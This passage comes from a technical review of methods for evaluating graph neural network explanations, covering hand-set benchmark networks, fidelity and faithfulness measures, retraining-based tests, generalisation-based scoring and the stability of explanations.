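The task that He and colleagues used for edge gradients, predicting each node's distance from the nearest infected node, comes from the infection test. In Longa and colleagues' version, the correct explanation for a node one or two steps from an infection is a path from an infected node. For a node further away, it is every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, because the network has to rule out an infection on all of them. But a trained network can predict "far away" by default, and for most architectures Longa and colleagues found no method that explained the "far away"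 class well.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues deliberately introduced a shortcut by training networks to detect a group $P$ while making a second group, $Q$, increasingly common in the molecules that contained $P$. The networks became worse at recognising $P$ alone and better at recognising $P$ and $Q$ together. CAM and integrated gradients followed this change most consistently, highlighting both groups more accurately as the shortcut grew stronger. Scoring the methods on both groups assumes that the networks used both, although when the shortcut was strongest, $Q$ alone would have been enough to classify the training data.

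Attribution accuracy also declined late in training, even without overfitting. The methods may have become less reliable, or the networks may have learned rules that matched the answer key less closely. These explanations are hard to distinguish with a benchmark that uses trained networks.

### Networks with a known rule

Researchers can address this problem by testing methods on a network whose rule they already know. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' star-graph test comes close, because a network that compares two colours correctly in every graph must count all the edges of both colours. Researchers can be more certain of the rule if they write it into the network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of tests for explanations in general, calls this a white-box check and lists linear models, decision trees and small networks with hand-set weights as examples.

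Monti and colleagues (2024) and Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) applied the idea to graphs in benchmarks they call "true to the model", where an attribution has to match the classifier's logic rather than the patterns in the data. According to Matuszek and colleagues, these benchmarks use classifiers with hard-coded logic on synthetic node classification tasks.

Matuszek and colleagues' own benchmark, WOMBAT (2026), applies 14 hand-set networks to real molecules. Each network detects one chemical motif, and the largest has seven message-passing layers. None of the motifs contains a ring, because ordinary message passing can't reliably detect specific rings.

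Each message multiplies terms for the sender, the receiver and the bond, so it is zero unless all three have the required type. A unit can also check for a minimum number of neighbours. To detect a nitrogen atom bonded to at least four carbons, for example, it adds up the messages from the carbons, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. Later layers combine these features into larger patterns.

One of the smallest networks detects the aldehyde group, which is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. Its single layer has two features per atom. Feature A is active at a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. Feature B is active at a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to any other atom. The readout checks whether both features are active at the same atom.

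Matuszek and colleagues tested every network on more than five million molecules without the motif, including many that resemble it, and found no errors. Some motifs had fewer positive cases, with only 24 molecules for the rarest.

They used two readouts. Let $p_i$ be the product of the final features at atom $i$, which is positive only if all of them are active:

$$r_1=\max_i\,p_i,\qquad r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_i\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Big).$$

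Both $r_1$ and $r_2$ are positive if at least one atom has all the required features. However, $r_1$ can grow without limit, while $r_2$ never exceeds 1.

### Seven methods on hand-set networks

The first two results columns give the mean AUROC over the 14 networks. The last column is for an additional hand-set network that detects molecules with both a bonded fluorine atom and a carbonyl group. This network uses a more common type of layer, GINE, which is a GIN layer that also uses bond features.

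| Method | 14 networks, $r_1$ | 14 networks, $r_2$ | GINE network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.708 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.649 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.656 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.708 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

With $r_2$, saliency and gradient times input give every atom a score of 0, so every pair of atoms is tied. If only one atom has all the required features, the readout reduces to $1-\max(0,\,1-p)$. This is Sundararajan and colleagues' flat function, for which saliency gives 0 but integrated gradients gives the full output.

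With $r_1$, the gradient methods do well but score lower on molecules with several copies of the motif, because the maximum passes a gradient to only one copy. The answer key in WOMBAT includes all the copies, whereas Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues accept any one of them, so the same attribution could get a perfect score from them.

Shapley value sampling ranked atoms well on average but made more mistakes on larger motifs. With $r_2$, it gave a perfect ranking for only 3 of the 22 molecules tested with the largest motif, while integrated gradients did so for all 22. More samples improved its results. SubgraphX is at some disadvantage in this test because it returns a set of atoms without ranking them.

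On molecules without the motif, nearly every explanation passed B-XAIC's outlier test, including saliency with $r_2$, which returned nothing useful on molecules with the motif either.

### Why the learned masks fail

GNNExplainer scored 0.5 on 13 of the 14 networks. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 random combinations of settings on a single molecule, for one of the simpler motifs, and none gave a correct explanation. The thresholds in these networks are a likely reason. The search starts with every edge gate near 0.5, so four messages of 1 add up to only about 2. Subtracting 3 and applying a ReLU gives 0, which leaves the search with no gradient for determining which gates to open.

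PGExplainer has a more basic limitation that training can't fix, since it can't distinguish edges whose atoms have the same final vectors. In these networks most final vectors are zero, even inside the motif, so it must often give an edge in the motif the same score as an irrelevant edge elsewhere. Training can also fail. For one of the simpler motifs, Matuszek and colleagues searched for good settings and ran PGExplainer seven times with the best ones, but it succeeded only once.

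PGExplainer did well only on the aldehyde network, where it learned a shortcut. It highlighted every edge at an atom with feature A, which usually worked because a carbon with feature A almost always has feature B too. The exceptions are formyl anions, in which the carbon has no other neighbour. PGExplainer also highlighted these, although the network correctly ignores them.

The same rule can be easier or harder to explain depending on how the network computes it. Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt the aldehyde network so that a single final feature marked the central carbon, and PGExplainer then ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule. When they instead moved this feature to the carbon's neighbours, the average AUROC was still 0.983, but only 5% of the rankings were perfect.

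### When integrated gradients credits an ignored atom

Integrated gradients also makes mistakes in WOMBAT, and these can be traced because the weights are known. In one molecule, a carbon outside the motif scored higher than some atoms inside the motif. With the rest of the molecule left unchanged, setting this carbon's features anywhere between zero and their real values did not change the output.

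A small function shows how such an atom can get credit. Let $x_1$ be an atom that the network needs and $x_2$ one that it doesn't, both equal to 1 in the real molecule:

$$F=\min\big(1,\;x_1(1+x_2)\big).$$

When $x_1=1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. But integrated gradients raises both inputs from 0 together, so the output along the path is $t+t^2$ until it reaches 1 at $t\approx0.618$. Before that point, raising $x_2$ raises the output, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0.19 and $x_1$ gets 0.81. The scores add up to exactly 1, so a completeness check wouldn't reveal that $x_2$ was wrongly given credit.

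The errors were most common for a motif that includes a nitrogen atom with three carbon neighbours. Integrated gradients gave an imperfect ranking for 173 of 1,137 molecules, about 15%. Some of these molecules have a nitrogen with a fourth carbon neighbour, a methyl group outside the motif. The network handles three and four neighbours with separate sets of units. At a point $\alpha$ on the path, the sender, receiver and bond terms are all multiplied by $\alpha$, so each message is $\alpha^3$ and the four-neighbour unit computes

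$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3).$$

This is zero until $\alpha\approx0.91$. After that, raising the methyl carbon's features increases the unit's value, and the later layers pass the increase on to the output. The methyl carbon gets most of its score near $\alpha=0.98$.

Removing the methyl group would leave the prediction at 1, because the units for three neighbours would produce it instead. WOMBAT's answer key therefore lists the methyl carbon as irrelevant. But the network used the four-neighbour units on this molecule, and those units require the methyl carbon. Even when every weight is known, whether the score is a mistake depends on whether an attribution should describe what the prediction depends on or how the network computed it.

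Matuszek and colleagues also built an aldehyde network that makes these errors common. Its extra layers pass on an atom's feature only if the atom has an active neighbour, as every bonded atom does. These layers don't affect predictions on real molecules, but they make the features depend on neighbours all along the path. The share of perfect rankings for integrated gradients fell from 100% to 7.6%.

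### How far the results carry over

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods. A hand-set network can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how common the failure is in trained networks.

Integrated gradients fell from 0.999 to 0.708 on the GINE network and never gave a perfect ranking in 9,999 molecules. A zero baseline removes an atom completely in the 14 main networks, but not in the GINE network. There, the atom next to a fluorine matters because it receives the fluorine's message, whatever its own features are. Setting those features to zero doesn't stop the message, so methods that score features tend to miss the atom.

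Integrated gradients, gradient times input and Shapley value sampling also miss the oxygen in the carbonyl group, because the network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros. Saliency highlights this oxygen, but apparently by accident, through gradients at the feature entries for other elements. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that scoring edges instead could help with the fluorine's neighbour. SubgraphX returns one connected piece, which is a problem when the two groups are at opposite ends of the molecule.

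Negative molecules are also harder to judge here. Only 15% of integrated gradients explanations passed the outlier test. But many negative molecules contain one of the two groups, which raises the output, but not enough for a positive prediction. An explanation that highlights this group is correct but fails the test.

### Synthetic biological signals

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, use trained networks and small graphs that imitate patterns of gene activity. Each node has one feature. The label depends on something different in each of four tasks: a single node, a hub and its neighbours, a connected pathway, or a cascade in which the signal grows from step to step. The networks had perfect test accuracy on all four.

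The table shows the share of the total absolute score that each method gave to the correct nodes, averaged over 20 test graphs. LRP here is layer-wise relevance propagation with node scores. The second column shows the share that the correct nodes would get if every node had the same score.

| Signal | Equal scores | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
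| Single node | 0.125 | 0.274 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.167 |
| Hub | – | 0.772 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.676 |
| Pathway | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.727 | 0.718 | 0.495 |
| Cascade | 0.417 | 0.496 | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.482 |

Integrated gradients assigned 65% to 93% of its total score to the correct nodes, compared with 27% to 77% for saliency. On the pathway task, where 5 of the 12 nodes are correct, saliency did little better than scoring every node equally, which would assign about 42% to the correct nodes.

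The methods rank differently if only the top node counts. On the single-node task, saliency ranked the correct node first in every graph, while integrated gradients did so in 70% of them. Saliency did better on this measure even though it spreads more of its total attribution over the other nodes.

The design of the test also favours integrated gradients. In the hub task, the hub's neighbours have features near 2 or −2, while a typical background node has one of about 0.24 in absolute value. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the feature, so a neighbour would score about eight times as high as a background node even if the network responded equally to both. This advantage would probably shrink if the important genes had ordinary levels of activity.

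Faber and colleagues' objection also applies here. All five pathway nodes rise or fall together with the label, so a network could classify the graphs from only some of them. An attribution that concentrated on those nodes would then be right about the network but miss part of the planted answer.

Higgins and colleagues also trained a neural network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue. They used four known cancer genes, each with its direct neighbours in a protein interaction network, as a substitute for a known answer. With integrated gradients, the average score in these neighbourhoods was 4.4 to 11.2 times the average elsewhere, but the AUROC was only 0.26 to 0.29, worse than chance. With saliency, the ratio was 2.0 to 2.8 and the AUROC was 0.56 to 0.60.

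Both results for integrated gradients can be true because a few neighbours have very high scores while most rank below a typical gene. The method could therefore help find a handful of candidate genes, but not rank all of them. Known cancer genes also provide a weaker test than a planted signal, since the network may be able to recognise a tumour from other genes.

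## How can an attribution be tested when the answer is not known?

Most real graphs have no known correct attribution to compare against. Nobody knows for certain which links should make a network flag a bank account, and a chemist may not know which atoms make a new molecule toxic. Researchers can still test an attribution against the network itself by changing the graph where the scores are high and recording what happens to the output. They usually call this a fidelity or faithfulness test.

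### Remove the highlighted part, or keep only that part

Let $S$ be the part of a graph $G$ that an attribution highlights, and let $F$ be the network's output for one class, usually a probability. The two standard measures are

$$\text{Fid}_+=F(G)-F(G\text{ without }S),\qquad \text{Fid}_-=F(G)-F(S\text{ alone}).$$

$\text{Fid}_+$ is occlusion applied to all of $S$ at once. It tests whether $S$ is necessary, so a good explanation should have a high value. $\text{Fid}_-$ tests whether $S$ is sufficient and is close to 0 if the network makes the same prediction from $S$ alone. Researchers average both over many graphs.

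For the mean model, with one edge highlighted at a time, the measures are:

| Highlighted edge | $\text{Fid}_+$, structural deletion | $\text{Fid}_-$, structural deletion | $\text{Fid}_+$, message suppression | $\text{Fid}_-$, message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $v$ | 0.833 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| $b$ to $v$ | 0.167 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $c$ to $v$ | −0.833 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The edge from $a$ is the most necessary under either removal. Which edge is the most sufficient depends on how a paper treats negative values of $\text{Fid}_-$. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats lower values as better, which favours $a$, because keeping only $a$ raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) takes the absolute value, which gives $b$ a perfect score of 0 under structural deletion, although removing $b$ barely changes the output.

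The 2022 survey also gives a combined measure, the harmonic mean of $\text{Fid}_+$ and $1-\text{Fid}_-$, which is low if the result on either test is poor. For example, it is 0.72 when $\text{Fid}_+$ is 0.6 and $\text{Fid}_-$ is 0.1, but only 0.10 when $\text{Fid}_+$ is 0.05 and $\text{Fid}_-$ is 0.

Other versions count changes of label instead of changes in probability. Kakkad and colleagues list two such measures. The probability of necessity is the percentage of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed, and the probability of sufficiency is the percentage whose prediction stays the same when only the explanation remains. A removal that lowers the predicted label's probability from 0.95 to 0.6 doesn't change the label, so the label version records no effect.

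The names vary too, so "fidelity+" scores in two papers may come from opposite tests. Di Mauro and colleagues call $\text{Fid}_+$ "necessity", but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as adding the highest-scoring features to an empty input and Fidelity− as removing edges in order of importance, which is roughly the reverse of the formulas above.

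### Explanation size and random baselines

Highlighting more of the graph usually improves both measures. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that the whole graph is a trivially optimal explanation. It is always optimal for sufficiency, but it may not be optimal for necessity when some edges count against the prediction. In the mean model, for example, removing all three edges lowers the output by 0.5, less than removing $a$'s edge alone.

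Papers therefore usually compare methods at the same sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Proszewska and Siddharth exclude sparsity from their measures because rewarding short explanations can favour ones that omit something important.

A random explanation of the same size is a useful baseline. *Probing GNN Explainers*, by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, compares seven methods with random edges and random node features on nine datasets. Each explanation keeps the top 25% of features or edges. The unfaithfulness score (lower is better) is the average distance between the network's predictions with and without the mask, over the target node and slightly altered copies of it.

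| Explanation | Credit defaults | Ogbn-arxiv citation network |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.431 |
| Random node features | 0.098 | 0.529 |
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.586 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.338 |
| Saliency | 0.092 | 0.528 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.528 |

GNNExplainer did no better than random edges on either dataset, and saliency barely beat random features. Random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the nine datasets.

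The attributions may still be correct, because the test measures sufficiency, and averaging gives random edges an advantage. If a node has 40 neighbours and the network averages their messages, ten random neighbours have roughly the same average as all 40, while the ten that raise the output most have a much higher one. Keeping only the edges that a correct attribution ranks highest could therefore change the prediction more than keeping random edges does.

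### When the cut graph is unfamiliar

The main objection to fidelity is that a graph with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the network is unreliable on such graphs, even if the removed part was irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues note that the correct explanation in MUTAG can be a nitro group with only two edges. Testing whether that group is sufficient means giving a network trained on whole molecules only those two bonds.

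Amara and colleagues found that a trained GIN classified the fragments that explain toxic molecules as non-toxic, so a correct explanation would fail the sufficiency test. The vectors that the GIN computed for these fragments were also closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones.

On datasets with known answers, they also scored three artificial explanations: the correct edges, random edges, and an inverted answer that gives the highest scores to the wrong edges. The correct edges had a faithfulness of only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset except Benzene. Random edges scored best on BA-2Motifs, where the label depends on a planted shape, and the inverted answer scored best by a wide margin on MNISTbin. On all datasets but one, deleting edges instead of setting their weights to zero also changed the top three methods in the ranking.

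Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers as testing sufficiency, and 14 of them do not account for unfamiliar inputs.

### Retraining on cut graphs in GInX-Eval

GInX-Eval makes the cut graphs familiar by training on them. For each attribution method, Amara and colleagues remove the top 10% of edges from every graph, fine-tune the network on the cut training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the cut test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. The GInX score at each level is 1 minus the accuracy, so it is high when the missing edges held information that the network can't recover. A second score rewards methods whose top edges matter most:

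$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big].$$

EdgeRank is 0.5 if accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the first 10% of edges are removed, and 0.3 if the same fall comes between 40% and 50% removal.

Fine-tuning fixed the most obvious fault of ordinary fidelity. On synthetic graphs with planted houses and grids, removing edges in the inverted order lowered accuracy without fine-tuning but not with it. With fine-tuning, removing the correct edges lowered accuracy sharply after 10%, and removing random edges lowered it after 20%.

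Amara and colleagues then tested 12 methods on six datasets. Random edges were more informative than those chosen by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer. GNNExplainer did about as well as random edges and the correct answer. They conclude that gradient methods and occlusion are uninformative, which reverses their own ranking by ordinary faithfulness.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In the paper's own results, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the correct edges on every dataset except Benzene. A test that hardly separates correct edges from random ones provides little evidence about methods whose accuracy falls between the two. Gradient methods and occlusion also performed poorly on every dataset except Benzene.

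Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a molecule's label depends on a nitro group, and molecules with a nitro group usually also have a certain ring. If the original network uses only the nitro group, a correct attribution highlights that group. After the group is removed, fine-tuning can teach the network to use the ring instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct attribution gets a low score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge the problem of correlated edges. On MUTAG, accuracy was still 85% after they removed half of the edges at random.

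The pattern of removals can also reveal the label. If a method always removes three edges around a nitro group and scattered edges elsewhere, the fine-tuned network can learn to predict the label from the gap. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes this leak as a general weakness of retraining on explanations. The test also takes a lot of computation, since 12 methods and nine removal levels require 108 fine-tuned networks for each dataset and architecture. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for occasional checks, such as validating a new measure, rather than routine use.

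### Removing only a few edges at a time

Robust Fidelity, from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and removes fewer edges from the graph. To test necessity, it deletes each highlighted edge with probability $\alpha_1$. To test sufficiency, it keeps all the highlighted edges and keeps each of the others with probability $\alpha_2$. It averages the change in output over repeated draws, 50 in the paper's experiments. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives the ordinary fidelity measures. The experiments use $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, so the graphs given to the network are missing only a few edges.

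To check the measures, Zheng and colleagues took correct explanations, deleted a known number of right edges and added a known number of wrong ones. A good measure should rank the altered explanations by how many edges are wrong. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the number of wrong edges. This correlation should be −1 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency.

| Network and dataset | $\text{Fid}_+$, ordinary | $\text{Fid}_+$, robust | $\text{Fid}_-$, ordinary | $\text{Fid}_-$, robust |
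|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

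The robust measures tracked the quality of the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while the ordinary ones often had little relation to it. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, every fidelity measure ranked the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalises poorly on node classification. The network may also have learned to use something other than the planted grid, in which case the number of wrong edges would be a poor standard for judging explanations.

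Removing only a small share of the highlighted edges has the same weakness as occlusion when edges are interchangeable. If either of two highlighted edges is enough for the prediction, ordinary necessity is 1, because the test removes both. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, both edges are removed in only 1% of the draws, so the robust score is 0.01 and a correct explanation looks almost irrelevant. If the network needs both edges, the robust score is 0.19.

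F-Fidelity, the later method, addresses two other weaknesses: some networks are unreliable after even a small removal, and removing a fixed share of a large explanation still removes a lot of the input. It therefore fine-tunes the network once on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their parts removed at random, and never removes more than that share of the whole input during the test. For example, if a graph has 100 edges and the explanation contains 40, removing half of the explanation would remove 20 edges, but with $\beta=0.1$ the method removes at most 10.

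The random cuts don't depend on any attribution, so they can't leak its pattern, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method. The paper's experiments use images, time series and text, so its evidence for graphs is indirect. Removing a tenth of the bonds may change a molecule more than removing a tenth of the pixels changes a photograph. The fine-tuned network may also rely on different parts of the input than the original network, which the attribution was meant to explain.

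### Testing by generalisation to new data

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a test that involves no removal. If an explanation has found the real cause of a label, a network that concentrates on it should cope better with unfamiliar data. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) takes these steps:

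1. Split a dataset into four ranges by a property such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary network on one range.
2. Extract the most common connected pattern from a method's explanations, and mark every node that matches it as relevant.
3. Train a second network with a penalty on its gradients at all the other nodes.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two networks on the ranges they did not see in training. EGS is the percentage improvement from the penalty.

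One study trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, with eight attribution methods. Guidance from the correct explanations improved a GAT in all 32 settings in the main table, by 0.01% to 10.58%. Most attribution methods also helped on MUTAG, but less than the correct explanations did. Gradient times input made the results worse for two of the four weight ranges.

These gains may be less consistent than they look, because Zhang and colleagues report only the best result among the three unseen ranges. Chosen that way, even a useless penalty would often show a gain. The guidance also doesn't suit every architecture. On molecules with a fluoride and a carbonyl group, guiding a GIN with correct explanations lowered its accuracy for two of the four training ranges.

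On TRIANGLE, where the label depends on planted triangles, most methods scored exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the second step. The common pattern often shrank to a path of three nodes, which matches almost anywhere in a graph, so no nodes remained to penalise and the second network was the same as the first. A score of 0 here results from the pattern matching and doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution was poor.

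EGS also measures something different from fidelity. If a network relies on a shortcut, an accurate attribution will highlight the shortcut, and using it as guidance should make generalisation worse. The low score would be correct for a chemist looking for the cause of toxicity, but misleading for an auditor who wants to know what the network uses.

### Building with one removal and testing with the other

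Fidelity also depends on how edges are removed. To test this, Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank arcs in two ways, once with the gate before normalisation to match structural deletion and once with the gate after it to match message suppression. They then scored both rankings under both kinds of removal. The score is the area under the curve of output loss as the top 10% to 50% of arcs are removed, so it is larger when the output falls sooner or further.

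The experiment covers nine graph-classification datasets and networks with two to five layers. It used ten trained networks at every depth for each combination of dataset and architecture, with explanations for up to 50 test graphs per network. The nine GIN combinations served as controls because the two removals are identical in a GIN. The largest difference in these controls was about 0.00001, consistent with rounding. The GCN and GATv2 on Tox21 were excluded because their predictions were almost constant, which left 11 combinations to analyse.

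Each ranking did better under its own kind of removal in nine of the 11 cases (see the discussion of integrated gradients). The table shows three of these nine and the two exceptions. Each entry is the area for the matching ranking minus the area for the other one.

| Dataset and network | Advantage under structural deletion | Advantage under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
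| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two planted houses, the message-suppression ranking did better under both removals. It also did better on average on BA-2Motifs, but the overall result was uncertain and changed with the number of layers.

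The mean model can't show this effect, because its three edges rank in the same order under both gates. The two orders can differ on a larger graph, because the nodes that receive messages have different numbers of neighbours.

This gives some methods an advantage when the test matches how they compute their scores. A paper that builds its scores by deleting edges and then tests every method by deleting edges may favour its own method, even if the others describe the network equally well. The direct evidence is for integrated gradients, and only three of the combinations use attention, all on molecules. GNNExplainer's masks showed the advantage less often, but the same ranking still got clearly different scores under the two removals in seven of the 11 combinations.

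Results also changed with the output measure. Di Mauro and colleagues used the raw class score, the margin between that score and those of the other classes, and the probability. Each ranking did best under its own removal in nine combinations with the raw score, eight with the margin and nine with the probability, but these were not always the same combinations. BA-2Motifs, for example, fits this pattern only with the probability.

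The raw score and the probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network gives two classes raw scores of 3 and 1, so the first has a probability of 0.88. If removing an edge changes the scores to 1 and −3, the first class loses 2 points but its probability rises to 0.98. The edge then counts as support for the class when measured by raw score, but as evidence against it when measured by probability.

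The result also depends on whether the test removes single arcs or whole edges. When Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed whole edges, the ranking based on the same type of removal as the test performed best in all 11 combinations. They recommend that papers state the type of removal, the output measure, the target class and whether the test removes arcs or whole edges. They also warn that a larger area doesn't in itself mean a better explanation.

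### High scores without an explanation

Measures of faithfulness can disagree even when researchers agree on how to remove parts of the graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reconsidering faithfulness in regular, self-explainable and domain invariant GNNs*. A self-explainable network selects a subgraph as part of its prediction, and a domain-invariant one aims to use only patterns that hold across different kinds of data. Di Mauro and colleagues summarise the result as showing that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. A method that ranks first on one measure may therefore not rank first on another.

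According to Di Mauro and colleagues, *GNN explanations that do not explain and how to find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) constructs explanations that score well without explaining the model. If so, a good fidelity score is not enough evidence that an attribution describes what the network does.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) studies "trivial explanations" in self-explainable networks, which are subgraphs that lead the network to the same prediction as the full graph. It shows that two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, although their explanations should differ for at least one of these graphs.

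The star graphs from the discussion of learned masks show why. One network predicts "yes" if red edges outnumber blue ones, and another predicts "yes" if there is any red edge. On the earlier graph with three red edges and one blue edge, a single red edge is enough for both networks to predict "yes". It therefore passes the sufficiency test as an explanation of either network, but it doesn't reveal which one counts edges.

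The necessity test can distinguish these networks on some graphs. Removing two of the three red edges leaves one red edge and one blue edge, which changes the first network's answer but not the second's. However, no single red edge is necessary in either network, so this works only if the test removes the right group of edges.

### Stability under small changes

Another test compares explanations of almost identical graphs. *Probing GNN Explainers* calls an explanation stable if it changes little when someone slightly alters a node's features or rewires a few of its edges without changing the prediction. Its instability score is a normalised distance between the two explanations, so a lower score means a more stable explanation.

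On the credit data, GraphMask scored 0.036, integrated gradients 0.140 and saliency 0.333. GNNExplainer scored 0.375, almost the same as random edges at 0.376. Part of GNNExplainer's instability probably comes from its random starting gates rather than from the altered graph. Running it twice on the unaltered graph would separate the two effects.

Stability isn't evidence of accuracy. A method that highlighted the same features for every node would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. On Ogbn-arxiv, GraphMask was the most stable method, with an instability of 0.125, but its unfaithfulness of 0.586 was the highest in the comparison, above both random baselines. An accurate explanation may also have to change when the label stays the same, for example if a molecule has two nitro groups and a small alteration makes the network switch from relying on one to relying on the other.

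Deliberate changes to a graph affect explanations much more than random ones do. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, found that altering two well-chosen edges could replace up to 70% of the edges in an explanation while the prediction stayed correct. Someone might therefore be able to hide why a network flagged an account without changing the flag.

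Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, note that most methods aim for fidelity within a size limit rather than for stability. Their method also rewards stability and familiar patterns, and lets the user choose how much each counts. It gave more stable explanations on MUTAG and BA-2Motifs.

A user can test the stability of a self-explainable network's explanations without introducing an outside change, by feeding an explanation back into the network and comparing the new explanation with the first. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study why the two often differ. Feeding the explanation back weakens the unselected edges, which changes the messages that reach every node and therefore the node vectors from which the network computes its edge scores.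 On BA-2Motifs, the scores of the correct edges hardly moved, and most of the changes affected unimportant edges.

Tai and colleagues use this difference to clean up explanations. If an edge's score changes by $\Delta$ between the two passes, they multiply the first score by $1-\eta\Delta$, or set it to 0 if that factor is negative. With $\eta=1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a score of 0.4, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score. The correction improved explanations across several networks and datasets and added about 4% to 6% to the computing time. It works only if the correct edges have stable scores, which they don't when training pushes the network too hard toward short explanations. At the strongest setting they tried, the scores of the correct edges also shifted with their surroundings, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.
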